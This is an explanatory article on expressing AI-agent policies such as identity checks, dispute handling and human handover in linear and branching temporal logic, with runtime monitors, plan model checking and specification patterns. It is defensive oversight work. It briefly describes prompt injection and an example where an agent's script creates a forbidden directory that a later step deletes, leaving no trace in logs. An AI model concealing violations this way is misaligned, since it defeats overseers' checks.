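# Translating written policies into temporal logic (LTL and CTL) to check the behaviour of AI systems

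## What does a temporal-logic formula say about a system's behaviour?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about what happens over time. Propositional logic joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", so a formula can require that a payment never come before a security check, or that every request get an answer. Philosophers devised it to study tense, and computer scientists adopted it in the late 1970s to state what a program should do while it runs. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model decides which software tools to call and in what order.

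The philosopher Arthur Prior invented tense logic, and Hans Kamp added the operators "since" and "until" in his 1968 doctoral dissertation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Temporal Logic*). *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) brought the idea to computing. Earlier work on program correctness had mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop, and that are correct if they produce the right output. An operating system, however, should keep running and answering requests. Pnueli reduced correctness for both sorts of program to two notions, invariance (a property holds throughout the run) and eventuality (one situation always leads sooner or later to another). *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1982) introduced computation tree logic (CTL), which deals with all of a system's possible futures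 at once.

These logics have a new use in checking AI agents, which choose their own sequence of steps. In a conventional banking program, the programmer writes the identity check before the payment, and the steps run in that order. An agent works out the order afresh for each customer, so the code no longer fixes it and somebody has to check it from outside. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, that a language model's plan can read fluently and still ignore an ordering constraint, such as authentication before data access, and that the resulting actions, such as an unauthorised payment, may be irreversible.

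### A bank agent and four rules

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service agent. Its tools let it verify a customer's identity, transfer money, issue refunds, open disputes about charges and hand the conversation over to a person. The bank has written four rules for it:

1. No transfer until identity is verified.
2. Every dispute opened is resolved or escalated.
3. The agent can always hand over to a person.
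4. A refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval for that charge.

Before a program can check these sentences, it needs a record to check them against and a definition of which entries in that record count as "a transfer" or as "verified".

The record, called a *trace*, is an ordered list of what the system did in one run. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds traces for tool-using agents from two kinds of event. A call event holds the tool's name and the arguments the agent passed to it, and a return event holds the tool's name and its result. The bank needs both because the agent can call the verification tool without getting a match for the customer.

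Fu and colleagues also record selected facts about the agent's computer at each step, because the text log and the computer's final state can both miss a violation. In their example, an agent editing a document runs a harmless-sounding script, `audit.py`, which creates a forbidden directory that a later cleanup step deletes. The log shows only that the script ran, and the directory is gone by the end, but a trace that records at every step whether the directory exists still contains the violation.

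An *atomic proposition* is a basic statement that is true or false at each point of a trace. For the bank, `verified` is true at the moment the verification tool returns a match, and `transfer` is true when the agent calls the transfer tool. The propositions `opened`, `resolved` and `escalated` mark the stages of a dispute (assuming one dispute per conversation for simplicity), and `handover` marks the arrival of a human colleague. Temporal logic uses only these truth values, so an amount or account number matters only if a proposition depends on it. The refund rule therefore needs `big_refund`, which is true when the agent requests a refund above $500, and `charge_approved`, which is true when the record already holds a supervisor's approval with the same charge number. Ordinary code compares the charge numbers before the logic is applied.

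### Linear temporal logic

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a single trace, whose positions are numbered from 0. The table gives the meaning of each temporal operator at a position *i*, where p and q may be atomic propositions or longer formulas.

| Formula | Reading | True at position *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| `X p` | next | there is a position *i*+1, and p is true there |
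| `F p` | eventually | p is true at *i* or at some later position |
| `G p` | always | p is true at *i* and at every later position |
| `p U q` | strong until | q is true at some position *j*, either *i* or later, and p is true at every position from *i* up to but not including *j* |
| `p W q` | weak until | `p U q` is true, or p is true at *i* and at every later position |
| `Y p` | previously | there is a position *i*−1, and p is true there |
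| `O p` | once | p is true at *i* or at some earlier position |
| `H p` | so far always | p is true at *i* and at every earlier position |
| `p S q` | since | q is true at some position *j*, either *i* or earlier, and p is true at every position after *j* up to and including *i* |

Formulas also use the usual connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"). The formula p → q is false only at a position where p is true and q is false. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at position 0.

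The clauses for the future operators follow De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, which takes only X and U as basic and defines the others from them. `F p` abbreviates `true U p`, and `G p` abbreviates `¬F ¬p`, since p always holds if its negation never does. The present moment counts as part of both the future and the past, as is customary in computer science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually prefer a strict version, in which "until" covers only later instants.

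Three of the bank's rules now have a formula:

- transfers: `G(transfer → O verified)`
- disputes: `G(opened → F(resolved ∨ escalated))`
- refunds: `G(big_refund → charge_approved)`

The transfer rule also has a version without past-time operators, `¬transfer W verified`: no transfer happens up to the point of verification, if that point ever comes. The two formulas are equivalent, that is, exactly the same traces satisfy them. Put U in place of W and the formula becomes stronger, because now verification has to happen at some point. A customer who asks about opening hours and leaves would then put the agent in breach. (The English word "until" leaves the choice open.)

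Here is the transfer formula on a trace of five events. T stands for true and F for false.

| Position | Event | `transfer` | `verified` | `O verified` | `transfer → O verified` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the agent calls the verification tool | F | F | F | T |
| 1 | the tool returns a match | F | T | T | T |
| 2 | the agent calls the transfer tool | T | F | T | T |
| 3 | the agent opens a dispute | F | F | T | T |
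| 4 | the agent escalates the dispute | F | F | T | T |

The formula is evaluated from the inside out. The columns for `transfer` and `verified` come straight from the events. `O verified` is false at position 0, where no match has come back yet. It becomes true at position 1 and stays true, because from then on there is a match at or before the current position. The implication in the last column could be false only at position 2, the only position with a transfer, but `O verified` is true there. Every row of the last column is therefore T, as G requires at position 0, so the trace satisfies the formula.

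The operator O is necessary because `verified` marks an event, the return of a match, which is over by position 2. This conversation follows the policy but would violate the simpler formula `G(transfer → verified)`, because the match and the transfer fall on different steps.

If the events at positions 1 and 2 are swapped, the agent calls the transfer tool before the match comes back. At position 1, `transfer` is true but `O verified` is false, because `verified` is false at positions 0 and 1. The implication is false there, so the last column has an F, and a single F in that column makes the G formula false at position 0.

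### Branching futures

The handover rule is a different kind of rule. If the agent never hands over in a conversation, that does not show that it was unable to. No LTL formula can express the difference between not handing over and being unable to, because, as De Giacomo and Vardi note, linear logics deal with the runs that happen and leave out those that were merely possible. A CTL formula is true or false at a state of a system, taking into account every path from that state.

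Take a toy version of the bank agent with four states. From `start` it may verify the customer or hand over. From `verified` it may make a transfer or hand over. After a transfer it goes back to `verified`, and after a handover it stays in that state. In each state except `start`, the proposition of the same name is true. Followed forwards from `start`, the possibilities form a tree:

```
start ──┬──► handover ──► handover ──► ...
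        │
        └──► verified ──┬──► handover ──► ...
                        │
                        └──► transfer ──► verified ──► ...
```

The tree is infinite although the system has only four states, because a transfer leads back to a state the agent has already been in.

Each temporal operator in CTL follows a path quantifier, either A (on every path) or E (on some path). At `start`, `EX handover` is true because one of the two arrows leads to a handover, and `AX handover` is false because the other leads to `verified`. `EF handover` is also true at `start`, because some path eventually reaches a handover. `AF handover` is false, because the agent could alternate between `verified` and `transfer` forever. `EG ¬handover` is true because no handover occurs on that endless path. For the until operator, `A[p U q]` requires `p U q` on every path and `E[p U q]` requires it on at least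 one.

The handover rule becomes `AG EF handover`, which means that from every state on every path, some continuation leads to a handover. The formula holds in the toy model, though the agent needs two steps to reach a handover after a transfer. A bank that wants a person to be one step away at all times needs `AG EX handover`, which fails at `transfer`. Removing the arrow from `verified` to `handover` would make `AG EF handover` fail too. The agent could still hand over from `start`, but a customer who had passed the identity check would have no way to reach a person.

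*Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gives an algorithm for this sort of check. It starts with the smallest parts of a formula and labels each state with the parts that are true there. For `EF handover`, it labels the `handover` state, then moves backwards along the arrows. `start` and `verified` get the label because they lead to `handover`, and `transfer` gets it because it leads to `verified`. All four states then have the label, so `AG EF handover` is true in all of them. The running time grows in proportion to the formula's length times the total number of states and arrows. On the computers of the day, the program handled several hundred states in seconds.

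### Safety, liveness and the end of a run

The transfer rule and the dispute rule differ in how a run can break them. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the classic definitions of safety and liveness properties in 1985. In the slides *Defining Liveness*, a safety property forbids some "bad thing". If the bad thing occurs, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. A liveness property requires some "good thing", and any unfinished run can still satisfy it, because the good thing may happen later.

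A transfer without prior verification is a bad thing in this sense, and so is a large refund without approval. The dispute rule is a liveness rule, because the agent could still escalate a dispute no matter how long it has been open.

This determines what a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks a formula against events as they happen, can report and when. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart give such a monitor three possible verdicts. It reports "true" if every continuation of the events so far satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

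On the five-event trace, the verdict on the transfer rule is inconclusive after position 0 and becomes true at position 1, because after a match no later transfer can break this formula. In the swapped version, the verdict becomes false as soon as the agent calls the transfer tool, and a monitor placed between the agent and the tool can block the call. The dispute rule gets no firm verdict until the run ends. After position 3, a dispute is open and may still be resolved. After position 4, the agent has escalated it, but the monitor still cannot report "true" because the agent might open another dispute and abandon it.

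The bank has to decide where a run ends. A dispute may take weeks, so if the trace stops when the customer closes the chat, the formula counts every pending dispute as a failure. A deadline also removes this difficulty. "Resolved or escalated within 30 days" is a safety rule, because a dispute that is neither resolved nor escalated violates it as soon as the thirtieth day passes.

Pnueli's logic is defined over infinite runs, which suit an operating system better than a customer chat that ends. De Giacomo and Vardi study the same formulas on finite traces, under the name LTLf. Most of the table above carries over unchanged, but some formulas change their meaning. On an infinite run, `G F ready` requires the agent to return to a ready state again and again. On a finite run, it requires only that the agent be ready at the last position, because "eventually" at that position can refer only to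 the position itself, and being ready there also satisfies "eventually" at every earlier position. `F G ready` reduces to the same condition. The dispute formula does not reduce in this way, because an implication separates its G from its F.

The operator X can also cause errors on finite traces. Suppose the bank forbids two refund requests in a row and somebody writes `G(refund → X ¬refund)`. If a conversation ends with a refund request, there is no next position, so `X ¬refund` is false there under LTLf and the formula is false for a run that broke no rule. `G(refund → ¬X refund)` avoids this error. The two formulas are equivalent on infinite traces, so the error can go unnoticed when someone moves a formula from an infinite-trace checker to a finite-trace one.

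The fault in the formula can also stay hidden because of how a finished run is extended. Fu and colleagues use nuXmv, an existing checker that expects infinite runs, so they add to each finished trace a final state that repeats forever, in which every proposition about tool events is false. A run that ends with a refund request then has a next position, one without a refund, and the faulty formula accepts the run. Whoever writes the formula has to know which convention the checker uses.

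### Checking a plan before it runs, or a run as it happens

*Model checking* tests a formula against everything a system could do. It takes the formula and a finite model like the toy agent above, which consists of a set of states, the possible steps between them, and the atomic propositions true in each state. It either confirms that the model satisfies the formula or, for a formula that should hold on every path, gives a counterexample, which is a path on which the formula fails.

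*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an agent's plan before the agent calls any tools. The system extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads). In CaMeL, a language model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, which an interpreter then runs. CaMeLoT turns each tool call, branch and loop in that program into a few states with steps between them. It labels the states with facts such as which tools the plan has already called and whether an argument comes from a trusted source. nuXmv then checks the result against rules like the bank's, written in CTL. If a rule fails, CaMeLoT rewrites the counterexample as plain-language feedback and the language model repairs its plan, up to a fixed number of times.

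Checking an agent's plan before it runs is most clearly useful when a violation would come late. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team whose policy requires approval before anyone isolates a computer from the network. An agent might spend a long time analysing an alert, reach the isolation step, and only then discover that it lacks approval. Checking the plan reveals the missing approval before the agent makes any tool calls.

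The method has two limits. First, to keep the model finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop can either repeat or exit after each pass, whatever the real program would do. The model therefore contains some runs that could never occur, and CaMeLoT may reject a safe plan because of one of them. Second, some facts are not available at planning time. If the agent will read the amount of a refund from a customer's message, checking the plan cannot establish whether the amount exceeds $500. Nikolaou and colleagues leave conditions on concrete values to CaMeL's own checks during the run.

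The agent also has to have a plan, but many agents choose each tool call only after reading the result of the previous one. The bank could model such an agent as a system in which any tool call may follow any other, but the transfer rule fails immediately in that model, and the failure doesn't show how the agent actually behaves.

A runtime monitor does not need a model of the system. It needs only the formula, the stream of events, and a way to determine whether each atomic proposition is true as events arrive. However, it checks only the current run. It can stop an unverified transfer, but this gives no assurance about later behaviour. It cannot check the handover rule at all, because a single trace does not record the options the agent did not take.

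Scoring uses the same information after the run has ended, so it has the complete trace and can give a final answer on the dispute rule. Fu and colleagues score agents this way on a benchmark of 200 ordinary tasks and 800 attack tasks. In their worked example, an agent calls a tool to read the file `README.md`, and the tool returns text that contains "hello". The trace has four positions, numbered from 0: an initial state, the call, the return and the repeating closing state. One formula requires the agent to read that file at some point, and another requires everything the reading tool returns to contain "hello". Ordinary code first works out where each atomic proposition is true: the two about the call are true at position 1, and the two about the return at position 2. The model checker nuXmv receives only those truth values, in a model with exactly one path, and finds both formulas true.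 CaMeLoT uses the same model checker, but here the result applies only to the one recorded run, not to others the agent might have produced.

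## How is a written rule turned into a formula?

A policy document rarely states its rules one at a time. Suppose the bank's handbook says, "The agent must be courteous, must make no transfer until identity is verified, and must see that every dispute opened is resolved or escalated." An author turning this into formulas first splits it into single rules and sets aside any that cannot be checked against a trace. The author then lists the propositions, chooses a formula shape and the part of the run it covers, writes the formula, and records each decision about meaning beside the original words.

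### Splitting and sorting the clauses

An author can safely split a rule at "and", because `G(p ∧ q)` is equivalent to `G p ∧ G q`. A duty containing "or" has to stay in one formula. If the author split "every dispute is resolved or escalated" into separate rules for resolving and escalating, an agent that resolved a dispute without escalating it would break the second rule.

Real requirements may need to be split or merged before they can be turned into formulas. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, worked through 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. One of them called for tracking the user's position, alerting the user at a boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop. The researchers replaced it with three requirements that the robot must all meet, which changed "and/or" to "and". One of the three turned out to be identical to a requirement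 that came from a different hazard. Splits and mergers like these reduced the 146 requirements to 117. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), the requirements for an aircraft engine controller grew from 14 to 42 after the researchers talked to the engineers and read their test cases.

Someone also has to give vague words a precise meaning. In the dressing project, "timely" became "within 5 ticks" in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in another, on the advice of an expert who had run dressing experiments. Clearing up ambiguities with this expert took about ten hours of discussion, or about four minutes per requirement. If the bank's handbook required "prompt" escalation, somebody at the bank would have to set the time limit.

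The courtesy rule cannot be checked from tool events, because no tool call or result is courteous or rude. It needs a human reviewer or some other test. Writing `G courteous` would not help, because the tool events do not determine whether `courteous` is true.

The transfer and dispute rules remain to be translated, and the propositions defined earlier cover both. A single proposition `dealt_with` could replace `resolved` and `escalated`, but the formula would then no longer show the "or". In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) require translators to show as much of a sentence's logical structure in the formula as the logic can express.

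### Specification patterns

Few authors need to write a formula from scratch, because they can use a *specification pattern*, a reusable formula shape for a common kind of rule. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett created the best-known collection of these patterns to make model checkers easier to use. Their paper *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999) illustrates the difficulty of writing formulas from scratch with the rule that an elevator may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of the doors there. The paper's LTL formula for this rule has five nested until operators.

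Most rules are simpler. The table gives four of the main patterns and the number of examples of each that Dwyer and colleagues found in a survey of existing specifications. The LTL formulas come from the page *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* on the Specification Patterns website, and the CTL formulas come from the companion page.

| Pattern | Rule | LTL | CTL | In the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
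| Absence | a never happens | `G ¬a` | `AG ¬a` | 85 |
| Existence | a happens at some point | `F a` | `AF a` | 26 |
| Precedence | b only after a | `¬b W a` | `A[¬b W a]` | 26 |
| Response | every a is followed by b | `G(a → F b)` | `AG(a → AF b)` | 245 |

In CTL, the weak until is an abbreviation. `A[¬b W a]` stands for `¬E[¬a U (b ∧ ¬a)]`, which means that there is no path on which b happens while a has yet to happen.

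The patterns began as a guess that most specifications fall into a few categories. To test it, Dwyer and colleagues gathered 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, tool builders, mailing lists and student projects, and classified each one by hand. Of these, 511 (92%) matched a pattern. Response, absence and universality made up four-fifths of the collection, with 119 examples of universality, which means that a holds throughout. Only one specification limited how many times something could happen, as the elevator rule does.

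The count is slightly generous because it includes 49 specifications that fitted only after the researchers added two new variants of the response pattern, and about ten whose formulas were plainly wrong but whose intent was clear. More than half of the specifications came from the researchers, their collaborators and their students, though outsiders' specifications fitted the patterns slightly better. A larger limitation is that the survey could include only rules that somebody had already chosen to check, for systems such as hardware protocols, avionics and databases, so it gives no estimate of how much of a bank's handbook would fit the patterns.

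The mix of patterns also varies by field. Precedence rules, like the bank's rule about transfers, made up only 5% of the 1999 survey. In the dressing project, 38 of the 117 requirements (32%) used "before" to put one event ahead of another.

### Where in the run a pattern applies

Each pattern also needs a *scope*, the part of the run in which it applies. Four-fifths of the surveyed specifications applied throughout the run. The other scopes start or stop at some event, which makes the formulas longer. Here is absence in all five scopes, where q is the event that starts the scope and r the event that ends it:

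| Scope | a does not happen |
|---|---|
| throughout | `G ¬a` |
| before r | `F r → (¬a U r)` |
| after q | `G(q → G ¬a)` |
| between q and r | `G((q ∧ ¬r ∧ F r) → (¬a U r))` |
| after q until r | `G((q ∧ ¬r) → (¬a W r))` |

"Between" and "after … until" differ only when r never occurs. Suppose the bank forbids refunds between the opening of a dispute and its resolution, and the agent opens a dispute, issues a refund and never resolves the dispute. This run satisfies the "between" formula, because `F resolved` is false and so the scope never starts, but it violates the "after … until" formula.

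The difference also matters for a runtime monitor, because when the agent requests the refund, it is not yet known whether a resolution will follow. With the "after … until" formula, the monitor can block the refund at that point, whereas with the "between" formula it could only report a violation once the resolution arrived, after the refund had been paid.

### The transfer rule

Treating "No transfer until identity is verified" as a case of absence (no transfers before verification) gives the wrong formula, `F verified → (¬transfer U verified)`. If the agent never verifies the customer, `F verified` is false, so the whole formula is true and the agent may make any number of transfers. As Dwyer and colleagues note, a rule with a scope holds automatically in any run where the events that mark out the scope do not occur.

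The bank wants a missing verification to rule out transfers altogether. That is precedence, applied throughout the run: `¬transfer W verified`.

The past-time version, `G(transfer → O verified)`, is true of exactly the same runs as `¬transfer W verified`. For one direction of the proof, suppose a run satisfies `¬transfer W verified` and a transfer happens at position *i*. The weak until then requires `verified` to be true at some position *j* with no transfer before it. So *i* is not earlier than *j*, and `O verified` is true at *i*. This holds for every transfer, so the run also satisfies the past-time formula.

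For the other direction, take a run that satisfies `G(transfer → O verified)`. If `verified` is never true, `O verified` is false everywhere, so there are no transfers and the weak until holds. If `verified` is true somewhere, let *j* be the first such position. `O verified` is false at every position before *j*, so no transfer happens before *j* and the weak until holds. The argument works for both finite and infinite runs.

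The proof depends on evaluating both formulas at position 0. At a later position, the weak until doesn't count a verification that happened earlier. Adding a G in front of it out of habit gives `G(¬transfer W verified)`, which requires `¬transfer W verified` to hold at every position. At a position where a transfer happens, it holds only if `verified` is true at that same position. The formula is therefore equivalent to `G(transfer → verified)`, the version that fails on normal conversations.

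A programmer writing a monitor may prefer the past-time version because it translates directly into code. `O verified` is true now if `verified` is true now or `O verified` was true at the previous position. The monitor therefore stores one bit, which it sets when a match comes back and reads when the agent requests a transfer. For the weak until, a tool first has to convert a formula about the future into a small state machine. The resulting monitor gives the same verdicts, but it is harder to see how its code corresponds to the formula.

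The past-time version is also easy to extend. If customers who log out must verify again, the formula becomes `G(transfer → (¬logout S verified))`, which means that at every transfer, the customer has been verified and has not logged out since. Without past-time operators, the bank would need two parts, `(¬transfer W verified) ∧ G(logout → (¬transfer W verified))`. Danso and colleagues note that past-time operators make some formulas shorter but do not let LTL express anything new. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form of formula in a monitor for AI agents, for example to require that an agent has validated its output files before handing them on.

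### The dispute rule

"Every dispute opened is resolved or escalated" is a response rule that applies throughout the run. Replacing a with `opened` and b with `resolved ∨ escalated` in the pattern gives `G(opened → F(resolved ∨ escalated))` in LTL and `AG(opened → AF(resolved ∨ escalated))` in CTL. A combination of propositions, such as `resolved ∨ escalated`, can replace any single proposition in a pattern.

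Dwyer and colleagues point out that the response pattern does not pair events one to one. If the agent opens two disputes and then escalates one, that escalation satisfies the formula for both. The formula therefore depends on the earlier assumption of one dispute per conversation. It also allows an escalation when there was no dispute. A bank that wants to forbid this has to add a precedence rule, `¬escalated W opened`.

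Assumptions like these belong in a written record. For each specification it collected, Specification Patterns' *Survey of Property Specifications* lists the requirement in English, the pattern, the scope, the formula, notes and the source. (The sample entry labels a CTL formula as LTL.) The bank's records might look like this:

| | Transfer rule | Dispute rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | "no transfer until identity is verified" | "every dispute opened is resolved or escalated" |
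| Pattern and scope | precedence, throughout | response, throughout |
| Formula | `G(transfer → O verified)` | `G(opened → F(resolved ∨ escalated))` |
| Choices | Only a returned match counts as verification. It lasts until the end of the conversation. A match from an earlier conversation does not count. A conversation with neither a match nor a transfer is fine. | There is no deadline. Escalation is enough, even if nobody acts on it. Each conversation has at most one dispute. The trace stays open until the bank closes the case. |

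The original wording of a rule should stay in the record even after everyone has agreed on the formula. In the dressing project, one requirement was for the robot to listen for speech while it played audio, and another was for it to stop the audio when the user spoke. Both became the same formal sentence about stopping the audio, so only the original wording shows that the requirement to listen was lost.

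### Structured English as a middle step

Some authors never write the formula themselves. They write the rule in a restricted form of English with a fixed meaning, and a program generates the logic. The main example is FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), which NASA developed and released as open source. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, describe its language, FRETish, in which a sentence has up to six fields:

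- **scope**: the mode of the system in which the rule applies, such as "in roll hold mode"
- **condition**: what sets the rule off
- **component**: the part of the system that has to obey
- **shall**: a fixed keyword
- **timing**: when the response is due, such as "always", "eventually", "before" or "within 30 seconds"
- **response**: what has to be true

Only the component, "shall" and the response are required. A NASA tutorial presents the fields as questions for the rule's author, such as "What condition triggers the response?" FRET selects a stored template based on the kinds of scope, condition and timing, then inserts the author's propositions into it.

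The bank's two rules could read:

- `Agent shall before transfer satisfy verified`
- `Upon opened Agent shall eventually satisfy (resolved | escalated)`

Chakraborty and colleagues show FRET's output for a "before" sentence of the same form. Translated the same way, the transfer rule becomes `verified V ¬transfer`. The operator V, "release", requires `¬transfer` to be true up to and including the first position where `verified` is true, or forever if there is no such position. This formula is slightly stronger than `¬transfer W verified`, which allows a transfer at the position where `verified` first becomes true. The two formulas agree on the bank's traces because each position holds one event, but they could differ if a position covered several parallel tool calls. The precedence formula in Dwyer and colleagues' 1999 paper likewise excludes simultaneous events, whereas the one on their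 website allows them.

The output for the dispute rule is longer. Going by FRET's formula for a similar "upon" sentence, it would be:

`G((¬opened ∧ X opened) → X F(resolved ∨ escalated)) ∧ (opened → F(resolved ∨ escalated))`

This formula is long because FRET treats the condition as a trigger. The duty arises when `opened` changes from false to true, or if `opened` is true at the start. With one event per position, this formula accepts the same runs as the short one.

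Authors can still make mistakes with triggers. Under the sentence "if altitude_hold_selected the autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude", the duty to maintain altitude begins when the pilot selects altitude hold and continues after the pilot switches it off. Another NASA slide avoids this by moving the condition into the response, so that the autopilot "shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude".

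If a requirement omits the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually". A ban on refunds written as `Agent shall satisfy !refund` therefore requires only that there be at least one moment without a refund.

To help rule writers notice such errors, FRET shows each rule as a diagram and explains it in English. A simulator also lets them change the events and see whether the rule still holds. FRET produces a future-time and a past-time version of every formula. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes robot software in which the past-time version goes to Ogma, a tool that generates runtime monitors.

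Language models can also do this middle step. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, use a model to break a requirement into a tree of scopes, relations and propositions, which is then converted to LTL by fixed rules. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) use a model to rewrite free text as structured English.

### What fixed shapes buy and what they cost

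If rules are translated using a small set of formula templates, experts can check each template once instead of checking every rule from scratch. FRET's developers ran their templates on generated traces, compared the results with what the definition of FRETish requires, and checked that the past-time and future-time versions were equivalent.

A mistake in a template also spreads to every rule that uses it. *Incorrect LTL Property Generation for Universality and Absence Before Patterns* (2019), an entry in the bug tracker of the German research institute fortiss, reports that one of the institute's tools produced `F a → (¬a U r)` for "a does not happen before r". The correct formula begins with `F r` instead of `F a`. The faulty one is equivalent to `¬a W r`, so users who asked for absence got precedence.

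Some rules don't fit any shape in the collection. Dwyer and colleagues' CTL formulas all concern what happens on every path, so none can express the bank's handover rule, `AG EF handover`, which requires only that some path lead to a handover. FRETish has gaps too. It cannot express "for every sensor", so Farrell and colleagues used a naming convention to cover all the sensors of the aircraft engine. They also added auxiliary variables to 7 of the 28 requirements for an inspection rover. Some of the 142 requirements for a lung ventilator could not be written in FRETish at all.

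An author can also choose the wrong pattern, and checking the templates will not reveal the mistake. `F verified → (¬transfer U verified)` correctly expresses absence before an event, but the bank meant something else. Dwyer and colleagues believed that patterns would make specifications more accurate and quicker to write, but their only evidence was their teaching experience. FRET's developers report that engineers on a NASA mission needed help at first but improved quickly because their requirements repeatedly took the same few forms. This is also an informal observation, without a comparison group of engineers who wrote formulas directly.

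## When does a rule need CTL, or a logic richer than LTL and CTL?

No LTL formula of any shape expresses the bank's handover rule, `AG EF handover`, and the proof is short.

An LTL formula holds of a system if it is true of every run the system can produce, so removing runs cannot make it false. Kfoury (2018), in *Model-Checking*, a set of lecture slides, uses this fact to distinguish LTL from CTL. In the four-state toy agent, `AG EF handover` is true. If we delete the two arrows that lead into `handover` from other states, only one run remains, in which the agent verifies the customer and then alternates between `transfer` and `verified` forever. The original agent could also produce that run, so every LTL formula that held of the original agent still holds of the reduced one. But `AG EF handover` is now false, because the agent can no longer reach a person. Therefore, no LTL formula is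 equivalent to it.

*Computation tree logic* (Randour, 2021), another set of slides, gives a general test for translating CTL into LTL. The test deletes every A and E from the CTL formula. If the resulting LTL formula is not equivalent to the original, no LTL formula is. For the dispute rule, `AG(opened → AF(resolved ∨ escalated))`, deletion gives the LTL version, which is equivalent, so the bank can use either logic. For the handover rule, it gives `G F handover`, which requires handovers to keep happening on every run. The toy agent satisfies the original rule because a handover is always reachable, but it fails `G F handover` on its endless run of transfers, so the rule has no LTL equivalent.

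### Eventually stable for good

LTL can also express rules that CTL cannot. Suppose the bank may update the agent's software once, at any time or never, and the service is unstable during the update. The model has three states, arranged as in an example of Randour's:

```
old version  ──►  updating  ──►  new version
  stable          not stable       stable
(can repeat)                    (repeats for ever)
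```

The LTL formula `F G stable` means that from some point on, the service stays stable. It is true of every run here, because the service is stable from the start if the update never comes, and from the step after the update if it does.

The nearest CTL formula is `AF AG stable`, which requires every run to reach a state from which all continuations are stable. The model does not satisfy it. On the run that stays in `old version` for ever, an update could still come at each step, so `AG stable` is false at every state along that run. If `AF AG stable` does hold in a model, every run is stable from some point on, so `F G stable` holds too. The CTL formula is therefore strictly stronger than `F G stable`.

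The example rules out only this one candidate, but *Branching Time Versus Linear Time* (Katoen, 2019) lists `F G a` among the LTL formulas that have no CTL equivalent. It also lists `F(a ∧ X a)`, which says that a holds at two successive steps at some point. Nobody had found a general procedure for deciding which LTL formulas have a CTL equivalent when *Deciding the Common Fragment of CTL with Past and LTL* (Benerecetti, Della Monica and colleagues, 2026) solved the problem for CTL with past operators. The remaining problem is to decide when those past operators can be eliminated.

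Speed is a poor reason for choosing between LTL and CTL. Checking time can grow exponentially with the length of an LTL formula, but not with the length of a CTL formula. But Randour and Katoen both point out that, unless P = NP, some rules have LTL formulas that are exponentially shorter than any CTL version. A larger logic, CTL*, includes both LTL and CTL because it allows path quantifiers and temporal operators in any combination. Its worst-case checking complexity is of the same order as LTL's.

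### Why a recorded run cannot settle an EF rule

A recorded run is a single path, so "on some path" and "on every path" mean the same thing. A model checker will still accept `AG EF handover` for a model built from one run, but the formula reduces to `G F handover`. Fu and colleagues add a closing state to finished runs, and no tool event is true in that state, so their checker would report the handover rule as broken on every run, even one that ended in a handover.

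Collecting more runs helps only in one direction. A handover in one of them shows that a handover was possible at that point, but a thousand runs without one do not show that it was impossible. To check `EF`, the bank needs a plan or a model. (Even then, `EF` is about what the agent can do, which is a separate matter from what it may do.)

### How CaMeLoT models a security agent's plan

CaMeLoT, the plan checker, builds such a model from the plan's code. A conditional in the code becomes four states: the branching point, one state for each outcome, and the point where the two branches rejoin. The model leaves out the condition itself, so either outcome may follow. The model also records which tools the plan has already called. These records stay true once set, so they replace the past-time operator O, which CTL lacks.

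Nikolaou and colleagues tried this on an agent for a security operations centre, the team that handles alerts about possible break-ins. Their safe plan has eight tool calls. The agent reads an alert, checks the sender's reputation, scans the attachments, confirms which computer is affected, creates a ticket, requests approval from the incident response team, isolates the computer and resolves the incident. They wrote seven rules for the agent, S1 to S7. Here are three of them, with shortened names for the propositions:

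| Rule | Description | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| S2 | human approval before strong action | `AG((isolate ∨ block_ip ∨ disable_account) → approval_requested)` |
| S4 | a ticket must be resolved or escalated | `AG(create_ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate))` |
| S5 | no immediate isolation | `AG(scan → AX ¬isolate)` |

S2 is weaker than its description. `approval_requested` becomes true when the plan calls the tool that requests approval, whether or not approval is granted. A plan that isolates the computer after a refusal therefore still satisfies the formula.

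S4 has the same shape as the bank's dispute rule, and loops cause trouble for it. Since a loop in the model can always repeat, there is a path that never leaves it. If a plan creates a ticket, loops over some log files and then resolves the ticket, S4 fails on that endless path even though the real loop would finish. In LTL, the author could add the missing assumption to the formula:

`G F ¬in_loop → G(create_ticket → F(resolve ∨ escalate))`

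This applies the requirement to deal with the ticket only to runs that do not stay in the loop forever. Such assumptions are called fairness constraints. As Randour explains, CTL cannot express most of them, so a CTL checker needs a separate mechanism to exclude unfair paths.

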